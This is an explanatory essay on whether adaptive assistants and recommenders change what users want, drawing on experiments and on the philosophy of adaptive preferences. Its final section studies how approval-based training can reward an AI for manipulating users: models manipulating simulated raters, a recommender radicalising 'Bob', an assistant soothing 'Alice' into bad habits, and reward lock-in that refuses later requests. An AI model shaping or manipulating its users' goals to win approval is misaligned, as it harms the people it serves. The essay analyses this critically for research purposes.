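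When a change in behaviour does last, the cause may be what the recommender has learned from the user's earlier behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and kept showing them a different mix of content after the campaign ended. Engagement stayed higher. Much of the evidence pointed to the changed feed as the cause, though the users' behaviour alone could have suggested that the campaign had persuaded them.

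The same could happen to Nora after one busy month. Her assistant would learn to put fast delivery at the top, and she would keep choosing it when she was no longer busy. To find out whether she now wanted fast delivery or was just following the suggestions, someone would have to restore the original suggestions and see whether she kept paying for it. Some habits do outlast their cause, as with the phone users in *Digital Addiction* who kept their use down after the payments ended.

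### Why repeated suggestions might change a taste

Psychologists have studied several ways experience changes what people like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three of them into mathematical models of recommender users and reviews the evidence for each.

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. It has strong support in general, including a review of some 200 studies, but many of the experiments used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. The most relevant ones used advertisements and products. In one, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra viewing raised their rating of a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention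 to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. Curmei and colleagues model the effect like this:

new preference = (1 − γ) × old preference + γ × content shown

This equation has the same form as the moving average that updates an assistant's goal weights, except that here the person changes. As an invented example, suppose Nora's liking for fast delivery starts at 0.3 out of 1 and γ is 0.05. After ten suggestions of fast delivery, her liking would be about 0.58, and after fifty, about 0.95. That effect seems far too strong. Curmei and colleagues warn that a model is probably wrong if it predicts that people end up consuming almost only one type of content. Their equation also treats seeing something and consuming it as the same event, although a person who sees an offer every evening might get tired of it.

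Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat actions that have had good results and avoid those that have had bad ones. If dinner arrives sooner than Nora expected, she becomes more likely to pay for fast delivery again, and if it arrives cold, less likely. Curmei and colleagues consider operant conditioning the hardest of the three effects to connect with recommendations. One of the closest experiments varied delivery charges, delivery times and prices at two online shops, and a significant share of participants moved to the shop with the better terms. But people who switch to a cheaper or faster shop may not have changed their preferences. Operant conditioning describes behaviour, so applying it to what people want requires a further assumption.

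Pleasure and displeasure tend to fade until people return to their usual level. This tendency, called hedonic adaptation, works against lasting change. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it on a 100-point scale three days later. Enjoyment of a song fell about 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. These experiments used the kinds of content that recommenders offer, but they lasted between seconds and days. If Nora adapts to fast delivery, the pleasure of a quick dinner will wear off, but she may keep paying for the delivery because she has come to rely on it.

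The three effects should differ once the suggestions stop. In the mere-exposure model, her new liking stays the same until she sees something else. In the adaptation model, she drifts back to her baseline whatever the assistant shows her. An experiment that kept measuring people after recommendations ended could help tell the effects apart. Curmei and colleagues tested their models only in simulation and say the models need checking against real behaviour before anyone relies on them.

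### Political opinions

People are usually prepared to defend their political opinions, which makes those opinions closer to endorsed goals than musical tastes are. The largest experiments have also been on political opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total.

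In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later watched a video on the same issue. They then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others saw an even split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

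The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Much of this was due to which videos were offered, since people picking at random would have moved by about 12 points. Attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and the two exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a substantial effect.

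In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos, and some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did shift modestly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the survey could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months or years of exposure might do what 23 minutes can't, that a small group of susceptible people might respond strongly, and that opinions on less familiar issues might be easier to change. Their recommendations also didn't take viewing history into account. But the shortness of the sessions doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments published in the same journal and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds, yet many of those studies had found effects.

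A longer experiment did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, people who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't detectably change.

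Moving people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and some users responded by following conservative activists, whose posts still appeared after those users returned to a chronological feed. Part of the lasting effect therefore came from the accounts people followed, and not necessarily from a change in their convictions.

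This asymmetry weakens some of the best-known null results. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. If an algorithm has most of its influence early on, an experiment that removes it later will miss that influence. In the same way, resetting Nora's goal weights after a year might not change her orders even if the assistant had influenced her, because by then she would have saved her favourite shops and paid for a delivery subscription.

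X's feed also differs from a shopping assistant because it shows people arguments. An offer of £6 delivery contains no argument against saving money, so any effect on what Nora thinks of thrift must be less direct. A summary of the X study from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than several weeks to shift. It is unknown whether a commitment to thrift is more like an opinion or an identity, and the answer may differ from person to person.

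### Endorsed values

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of endorsement is a chatbot experiment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another. For each, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and completed a standard questionnaire about the importance of different values. Before advising on the second dilemma, most participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The rest read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

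After talking with a chatbot, people placed more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from values about self-advancement. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. People's ratings of their chatbot didn't predict how far their values had shifted.

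A change that fades within one task isn't worrying user drift. Rahman and colleagues note that a person's broader ranking of values usually changes over years, while the values active at a particular moment respond to the situation. However, a temporary shift could have permanent effects if a system recorded it. If ten minutes of conversation made Nora care a little less about saving, and she accepted an expensive hotel before the effect wore off, her assistant would count the booking as evidence against thrift and might keep the lower weight on saving after her values recovered.

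The effects of some deliberate attempts to change people have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. They also cite a 30-minute exercise that had detectable effects on reported values after four weeks. So people's values can change, at least when someone sets out to change them. An assistant that learns from what users accept has no such aim, but it may make thousands of suggestions, whereas these studies used a single session.

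No published study appears to have measured people's endorsed goals, given them a recommender or assistant that adapted to their choices, and measured the same goals again months later. Pappalardo and colleagues sorted the studies in their survey by outcome. Their categories included the variety and quantity of what people consume, filter bubbles, inequality and polarisation, but none was for what users value. The nearest was radicalisation, which covers movement towards an extreme and would not include someone who slowly stopped caring about money.

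Newer studies of AI assistants have begun to follow people over time, but they measure outcomes other than changes in what people want. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a five-day randomised trial of personalised language models with 992 people, which measured how close they felt to the AI, how willing they were to seek personal advice from it and whether they regretted what they had disclosed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a follow-up of participants about a year after a five-week experiment, with problematic use as the main outcome. Nora could score well on all of these measures even if she had lost interest in saving.

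Records of accepted suggestions can't show whether recommendations change what people want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between a system's behaviour, people's patterns of use and the outcomes for users. It proposes judging whether users are still in control by checking whether they understood a recommendation's purpose, considered real alternatives and could refuse or revise the recommendation.

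Without such a study, any claim about whether assistants change people's endorsed goals is an extrapolation from research on films, music, politics and ten-minute conversations. Following Nora alone wouldn't show whether her assistant changed her goals, because people also change their minds about money when they get a pay rise or have a child. Researchers would need to randomly assign users to an assistant that adapts or one whose goal weights stay fixed, and then see whether the two groups' goals diverged.

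## Is a goal that has shrunk to fit the suggestions still the user's own?

A goal that has shrunk to fit the suggestions can still be the user's own if the user would accept the change after learning how it came about and seeing the alternatives again. Suppose that after a year with her assistant, Nora says calmly and sincerely that saving money no longer matters much to her. Someone must then decide whether the assistant should follow her present view or the instruction she gave at set-up. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the early 1980s, usually ones involving poverty or oppression. Most agree that some preferences deserve less weight because of how people came to have them, but they disagree about which ones and why.

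### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1982) uses the story to argue against utilitarianism, which he took to judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he believes he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. An assistant would use the same circular reasoning if it stopped showing Nora cheap options and then cut the weight on thrift because she had stopped wanting them.

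Elster thinks the fault lies in how the preference formed. The fox found it unpleasant to want what he couldn't have, and a process he neither chose nor noticed relieved the tension. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person recognizes her frustration, understands its cause, and deliberately sets out to want something else. Someone who misses a promotion might decide that the top job was never worth having, which is sour grapes, or rearrange her life to enjoy the free time her present job allows, which is character planning. Adaptation tends to downgrade what is out of reach, while character planning tends to upgrade what is within reach. Adaptation also often overshoots, so that people want even less than they could get. But Elster thinks that in general we can tell the two apart only by looking at how the person came to want what she wants.

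He also separates adaptation from learning. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what city life is like, or may just have got used to it. Moving back to the country will restore the old preference if the worker had only got used to the city, but the move alone won't restore it if the worker had learned something. But a preference that doesn't reverse isn't proof of learning, because some addictions don't reverse either.

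### What people have stopped wanting

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argues that very deprived people may lack the courage to want what others confidently want, and that they adjust their desires to what seems feasible. When they don't ask for something, they may only have lost hope of getting it.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum repeats one of Sen's examples. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% described it as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. A government that sent doctors wherever people complained would have sent them to the men, even though widows tend to be especially short of health care and food.

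Sen still thinks that desires are useful evidence of what people value. But a person can value something without missing it, and he sees nothing puzzling in someone who says that she still values a thing and has learnt to be happy without it. He thinks that what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection" is a better guide than her desires.

Nussbaum objects that Elster's account condemns too much. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave that up, as most short people give up on playing professional basketball, and people who adjust in this way are often better off. She thinks adjusting is harmful when people stop wanting something they have a right to, or never learn to want it. In Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently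 felt no anger about this, because they had known nothing else. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to return to their earlier lives.

Unlike the fox, these women had not given up a desire they once had. The same could be true of someone who has used an assistant since childhood and never formed a view about privacy, so comparing her present goals with her earlier ones would show no change.

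The philosopher Serene Khader also judges adapted preferences by whether they are compatible with flourishing, but she gives the person's own second thoughts a larger role. On her account, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. The right response is to improve the person's options and invite her to reconsider, rather than overrule her.

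If we judge by whether Nora is deprived or flourishing, her £6 deliveries look harmless as long as she can pay the rent. They would look worse if they left her with no money for an emergency. Her indifference to privacy would be more serious if a violent former partner could find her through an app that shares her location.

### Explanations that have to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never adequately explains why. Its being unconscious can't be the whole explanation, since people seldom set out to become hungry or sleepy, and nothing is wrong with wanting food or rest.

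According to Colburn, autonomy consists in deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for yourself has two conditions:

- **Endorsement.** If you reflected on what to pursue, you would judge this thing valuable. You need not actually have done the reflecting.
- **Independence.** Your reflection is free from factors that would make it wrong to say you were deciding for yourself.

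Covert influence breaks the independence condition. An influence is covert if it can explain what you want only while it stays hidden. Colburn borrows the example of a cinema that flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. People go out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Once they hear about the adverts, the original explanation no longer holds as it stood. They may find other reasons to want ice cream, or they may disown the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox could not sincerely go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

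### The case against following the new preference

Applied to Nora, the argument runs like this:

1. The assistant narrows the options she meets.
2. Her preferences shift to fit those options.
3. She is unaware of the process.
4. A preference formed in this way has no authority over what the assistant should do.

If all four premises are true, the assistant should disregard her new indifference to thrift. But each of them needs qualification.

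#### Does the assistant narrow her options?

A defender of the assistant can say that free delivery is still available and that Nora can find it by scrolling. The fox had no such choice. Elster offers a test that seems to support this reply. If someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want.

However, the test works only if Nora knows she is free. Elster adds that people's preferences may adapt to their situation as they perceive it. Where few people rise in society, people may expect that nobody will and aim lower than their real chances justify. An assistant could therefore affect Nora's preferences as if it had narrowed her options, just by changing what she thinks they are.

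How far it does this depends on the goal. After three rounds of the worked example, she would still see the occasional thrifty suggestion, so she would be unlikely to conclude that cheap options had disappeared. But she might easily never hear of a travel app that works without access to her contacts.

The comparison with the fox has another weakness. He stopped wanting the grapes because wanting them frustrated him, but Nora can't be frustrated by an option she never thinks about. If thrift fades, familiarity and habit are more likely causes than frustration, though Elster counts getting used to something as adaptation too.

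#### Have her preferences shifted?

This premise is a hypothesis, because nobody seems to have tracked people's endorsed goals over months of using an assistant. It is also ambiguous, because Nora may have grown content with paid delivery while still thinking she ought to save. Sen distinguishes being satisfied with something from valuing it, and an assistant that ignored this distinction would mistake Nora's contentment for a change in her goals.

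She may also have the facts wrong about free delivery. In the French version of the fable, the fox wrongly decides that the grapes are too green, but his tastes haven't changed. The premise supports the argument only if she knows the facts and still endorses thrift less than before.

#### Is she unaware of the process?

Nora probably knows that her assistant learns from her choices, but she is much less likely to know the details. At 20 suggestions a week, the assistant in the worked example would cut its thrifty suggestions from about 43 a month to about three.

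By Colburn's standard, Nora's ignorance of those numbers makes the influence covert only if the process could not explain her preference once she knew about it. Many habits persist after people learn what caused them. People can know that they love certain songs because the radio played them constantly when they were fifteen, and still love them. If someone showed Nora the two figures and she said she still preferred to have her evenings free, her preference would not have depended on her ignorance. The assistant can't assume that her preference depends on not knowing, but it can test this by telling her.

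Nora might even have asked for the change. In a footnote, Colburn considers a person who has failed to change herself and decides to turn to an expert in covert persuasion. She knows she chose this, even though the techniques are hidden from her. Likewise, if Nora had asked her assistant to help her stop fretting over small sums, her fading interest in thrift would be closer to character planning than to sour grapes. It would also reflect a meta-preference about how her goals should change.

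#### Does the preference lose its authority?

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn's argument doesn't establish that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Bruckner had already defended many adapted preferences as fully rational, using the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. On this view, it doesn't matter that suggestions shaped Nora's taste for fast delivery as long as she would endorse that taste on reflection. The view is attractive because almost everyone's tastes depend partly on what was around them, as when people come to love the food they grew up with or the towns they could afford to live in.

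But the same influences can shape a person's reflection. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reflective judgement favours obedience, but it seems less trustworthy than her reluctance to wash the dishes. If an assistant spent years describing every choice in terms of minutes saved, Nora might look back at her thriftier self and see only someone who wasted time.

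Dale Dorsey's "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017) makes the broader objection that if a preference deserves less weight than usual, the reason isn't that it is adaptive. The women in Andhra Pradesh needed clean water however they came to feel about it. If Nora is mistaken about what free delivery is like, her mistake would matter just as much had she picked it up from a friend.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by identifying an error specific to some adapted preferences, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. The fox, for instance, might still say that he likes only ripe grapes but change what he counts as ripe. Nora would make a similar change if she still said she chose "good value" but now meant the most time saved rather than the lowest price. An assistant could look for this error, but a person who openly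 says that she used to care about price and now cares about time wouldn't be making it.

Dorsey's objection doesn't rule out a more modest worry. A person's liking for an option is weaker evidence of what she values when she has seen few alternatives, and the assistant has even more reason for caution if it chose those alternatives. This would be true even if Nora's new preference were perfectly rational.

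The argument also can't show that her old preference should prevail. Nora may have learned thrift from parents who were poor, and never reconsidered it when she began to earn a good salary. In that case, the old goal was itself an adaptation. Elster describes a similar problem with the farm worker. If he always prefers the place where he is living, whether country or city, then asking him which he prefers can't settle where he would be better off.

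It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that, when an assistant has helped narrow what a user sees, her reduced interest in a goal is not enough by itself to justify cutting the goal's weight. The assistant should first find out whether she would still be less interested after a fair look at the alternatives. If she would, keeping the old weight would be reward lock-in.

### Resignation about privacy

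The closest real case comes from privacy. The communication researchers Draper and Turow call it "digital resignation" when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies' practices encourage this feeling.

A resigned user accepts tracking just as an indifferent one does, so acceptance alone can't distinguish them. But the resigned user still wants privacy, and Elster treats such unfulfilled wants as some evidence that a person's desires have not adapted to what she can get. Her endorsed goal has stayed the same even though her behaviour has changed, so an assistant that cut the weight on privacy would produce model drift rather than user drift.

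Resignation may not last, though, because it is uncomfortable to go on wanting something you can't have, and that discomfort drives the fox to change his mind. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. Jayamma neither complained nor wasted energy being upset, because she thought nothing would change. A person who has clicked through consent forms for ten years might similarly end up saying she has nothing to hide. Sour grapes explains her case better than it explained thrift, because she knows what she has lost and believes she can't get it back.

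The response to Apple's tracking prompt suggests that many people had not reached that point, since large numbers refused tracking once it took only a single tap. We can't tell from the refusal rates alone whether they had wanted privacy all along or whether the easy refusal revived the wish.

Someone might conclude that privacy is a lost cause and deliberately train herself to stop minding. This looks like character planning, and it isn't covert, because she knows exactly why she changed. Yet companies would be wrong to treat her indifference as ordinary permission. Colburn mentions a related worry, from the philosopher David Zimmerman, about people who set out to eliminate their desires because their options are drastically limited. An account based only on awareness has trouble explaining what is wrong in such cases. Nussbaum and Khader can explain it because they also consider what the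 person gave up and her circumstances at the time.

### When suggestions help people understand themselves

A goal can also shrink because the user has learned something true about herself. For Brown, authenticity includes both acting on the desires you endorse and understanding what those desires are. He argues that recommenders that learn from behaviour make the first harder but can help with the second. One of his examples is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who began to question her sexuality after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and who realised for herself that she was bisexual.

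Nora might have a smaller realisation of this kind when she sees a screen full of fast deliveries. She might admit that she cares more about free evenings than about saving £6, and that she had always felt she ought to say otherwise. Her stated goal would shrink, but she would understand herself better than she did at set-up.

Nora could draw this conclusion from suggestions that had little to do with her. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her social media feed fills with content aimed at conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she behaves like one, and she limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the content mainly because of her neighbourhood. Nora could likewise decide that she is a spender at heart because of a list based on what her neighbours buy. Brown proposes that recommenders explain their suggestions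 and let users control them, but an explanation would help Nora only if it were accurate.

### Three changes of heart

Imagining three different histories for Nora makes the accounts easier to compare. In the first, she inherits £300,000 and starts to spend freely. In the second, her apps have shared her data by default for six years, and she no longer thinks about privacy. In the third, she set thrift as a goal only because her father approves of it, and she drops the goal after a year of paying for deliveries.

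| What makes a change suspect | Inheritance | Forgotten privacy | Thrift to please her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnoticed adjustment to limited options (Elster) | Not suspect. Her options have grown. | Suspect if she stopped caring because control seemed out of reach. | Depends on whether she thought about it or drifted. |
| The loss of something important to a decent life (Nussbaum, Khader) | Not suspect. | Suspect if the sharing exposes her to serious harm. | Not suspect while she can meet her needs. |
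| An explanation that has to stay hidden (Colburn) | Not suspect. She can point to the money. | Suspect if her indifference depends on not knowing about the defaults. | Not suspect if she can explain why she dropped it. |
| A lack of endorsement on reflection (Bruckner) | Not suspect if she approves. | Unknown until she thinks about it. | Not suspect if she approves. |

The inheritance is the easiest case, and it shows that a reversible change in goals isn't always a sign of trouble. Nora would probably start saving again if she lost the money, and for Elster that reversibility is a mark of adaptation as opposed to learning. But there is nothing wrong with her change, because people should spend differently when they have more money. A better sign of trouble is a goal that returns when the suggestions change and everything else in her life stays the same.

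In the privacy case, Nora may not have changed her goals, since forgetting a goal is different from rejecting it. Colburn's endorsement condition concerns what she would judge valuable if she reflected, so she can still endorse privacy even if she hasn't thought about it for years. The assistant should remind her of the goal and ask about it before concluding anything from her silence.

The goal Nora held to please her father is the hardest case for the argument in premises. If the assistant narrowed her options and her preferences shifted without her noticing, then under that argument the assistant should disregard her new view, and a designer might be tempted to restore a goal that was never really hers. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. Most people would be glad if she stopped wanting to be a lawyer, even if she had drifted into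 the change. Similarly, a year without reminders about money may have shown Nora that she didn't miss saving.

Still, an assistant shouldn't assume that a goal isn't the user's own because someone else benefits from it. Sen points out that people often act for reasons other than their own well-being. If Nora was saving to pay for her father's care, she may fully endorse thrift even though she would gain nothing from it herself.

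### Testing a changed goal

The most direct test is to show the old options again. For a month, the assistant could list free and paid delivery together every time, vary which came first, and change nothing else. If Nora started choosing free delivery much more often, her apparent loss of interest in thrift probably depended on what the assistant had been showing her.

Elster notes that when the options change, a person may be released from adaptation or may adapt again to the new ones. If the assistant replaced fifty fast deliveries with fifty free ones, Nora might get used to those instead, and her choices would be weak evidence of what she endorsed. The assistant should therefore show both options equally. Even then, if she keeps paying for fast delivery, she may have changed her mind or may only be following a stubborn habit.

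The assistant could also check how the user ranks options that were on the list throughout. Elster tentatively suggests that if a person's preferences are autonomous, a change in the available options should not completely reverse a strict preference between any two options. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but that gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries.

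Suppose that Nora originally ranked her delivery options like this:

free tomorrow > £2 this evening > £6 within the hour

The assistant then stops showing free delivery. She may well stop caring about the difference between free delivery and the £2 slot, and Elster's condition allows that. But if she now ranks the £6 delivery above the £2 one, the loss of the free option doesn't justify the reversal, since the other two were available all along. She could still have a good reason for it, such as an inheritance, so the assistant should ask her what has changed.

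Asking is most useful if the assistant also explains how the change happened. It could say that she once asked it to keep spending down, that it made about 43 thrifty suggestions in the first month and three in the last, and that it made fewer because she usually declined them. Then it could ask whether she wants thrift to count for as much as before, for less, or only for larger purchases. If she accepts the change knowing this, it no longer depends on her being unaware of how it happened. If she is annoyed, the assistant has good reason to restore the weight, at least while she decides what she wants.

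Nora's answer depends partly on the question itself. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. The lawyer in his example might begin to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks if she had always seen herself working in law. A question from an assistant could have the same effect, and one that mentioned wasted money would push Nora towards thrift. She should therefore be able to answer again later, after she has had time to consider both options.

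The tests can give different results. Nora might say she still wants to save but keep paying £6 when free delivery is right beside it. She began with this same conflict between choice and endorsement, so it gives the assistant no reason to delete the goal. Or she might say she no longer cares about thrift but choose free delivery whenever she sees it. The assistant can then keep showing both options, which takes very little effort from her and doesn't require it to decide which answer reflects her real goal.

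When the evidence is mixed, the assistant should be more cautious about dropping goals whose loss could do serious or permanent harm. Nussbaum argues that politics should secure people's ability to do certain things without requiring them to do those things. An assistant could follow the same principle by making sure that Nora can still choose privacy or build up emergency savings, without choosing for her. It needs much less evidence to stop mentioning cheaper toothpaste.

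Tests of this kind may also leave Nora less content. Elster imagines a society in which industrialisation raises people's incomes but raises their hopes even faster, so they are less satisfied than before but wouldn't go back. He argues that some loss of satisfaction can be worth accepting if people gain autonomy. His argument is persuasive for the villagers who began to demand clean water, but less so for Nora if her assistant reminds her every evening of a goal she has considered and dropped, and the reminders only make her feel guilty over £6.

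## Does training on approval reward an assistant for changing its user?

Training on approval rewards an assistant for changing its user if the change raises the approval measured in training. Researchers have used mathematical models to show when this incentive arises, and in experiments, language models have learned to manipulate simulated users to get good ratings. Studies of deployed assistants have found flattery and some users who regret following advice, but they have not shown that training led an assistant to change anyone's endorsed goals.

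### Side effects and strategies

In the worked example, Nora's assistant cut the weight on thrift just by counting acceptances. If seeing many fast-delivery offers also made her care less about saving, that change would be a side effect, because the counting rule doesn't depend on her future tastes. Given the same acceptances, it would produce the same suggestions for someone whose tastes could never change.

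Now suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to maximise the number of suggestions Nora accepts over a year. If her tastes change so that she is easier to please, she accepts more suggestions, and training reinforces whatever behaviour changed her tastes, even if nobody at the company intends this.

Suppose Nora accepts 8 of an assistant's 20 suggestions each week. If the assistant spends three weeks pressing her to turn on one-tap fast delivery, she gets annoyed and accepts only 4 a week. After that she has the habit and accepts 12 a week. The assistant loses 12 acceptances during the push and then gains 4 a week, so it makes up the loss by the end of the sixth week, counting from the start of the push, and has a higher total from then on.

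A training horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count in training. With a horizon of one suggestion, training would never favour the three-week push, because the later acceptances wouldn't count. A one-year horizon would include them, so training would favour the push if the assistant happened to discover it.

A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline wins a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the site later. Training a system on a year of clicks penalizes such headlines because the lost trust lowers its score, while training only on the next click doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

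A longer horizon therefore has mixed effects. It gives a system time to influence the user slowly and to regain any reward it loses in doing so, but it also means that influence that backfires later reduces the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all the incentives to influence the user. With Nora, a one-step assistant might exaggerate how soon a delivery slot will fill up, while a one-year assistant might gradually teach her not to look at prices.

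### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem with a single, fixed reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a model in which the person doing the scoring can change. It has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **Θ**, the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions.
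- **A**, the actions open to the AI system.
- **T**, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- **R**, a separate reward function for each cognitive state in Θ.

The same action can therefore score well or badly depending on which version of the person judges it. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob normally hates the content and scores it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at +100. If the system stops showing it, he goes back to his old self.

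Suppose that each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, as when a recommender learns from clicks, and that doing nothing scores zero. Showing him the content at every step then earns −100 once and +100 at each later step:

total reward = −100 + 100 × (horizon − 1) = 100 × (horizon − 2)

| Horizon | Do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 |
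| 3 steps | 0 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. If Bob objected more strongly at first, the horizon would only have to be longer. For example, if he scored the first video at −1,000, the strategy would be best over any horizon longer than 11 steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, influencing the person is the best strategy over a long enough horizon. An assistant would gain by making Nora less thrifty only if that made her easier to please. If it could find thrifty suggestions that she accepted as readily as fast deliveries, it would gain nothing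 by changing her.

The numbers don't establish that Bob's first opinion is the right one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the videos are replaced with piano lessons, for example, Bob becomes a child who hates practising and grows up to love music. The designer therefore has to decide before training whether the earlier or the later Bob should judge the system, which raises the philosophical disputes about adaptive preferences again.

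### Which Alice should the assistant serve?

Carroll and colleagues illustrate that decision with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can respect her first request or her new one.

In a second version of the story, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction is real, and she approves of how the assistant influenced her, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

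One obvious fix, judging the assistant only by what Alice wanted at the start, creates reward lock-in, because the assistant would go on refusing her requests even if she recovered and her doctor relaxed her diet. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, drawing him back in if he loses interest. Asking him again every few months might not help, since a locked-in Bob would keep saying he was happy.

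Judging an assistant by its user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should keep him writing, although he would later score every step at −10.

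The researchers compared eight ways to score an assistant whose user can change.

| Objective | How it scores the assistant | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial | By the preferences the person starts with | Creates reward lock-in, and can still push people away from those preferences |
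| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | By present preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the assistant | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic | By the next step alone | Permits clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
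| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Allows only behaviour that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

All eight approaches either permit undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be useful. The last, the researchers' own proposal, works best when the different versions of a person mostly agree. Both Alices might welcome a healthy meal that tasted good, but they would never agree about the fast food, so the assistant could do nothing about it.

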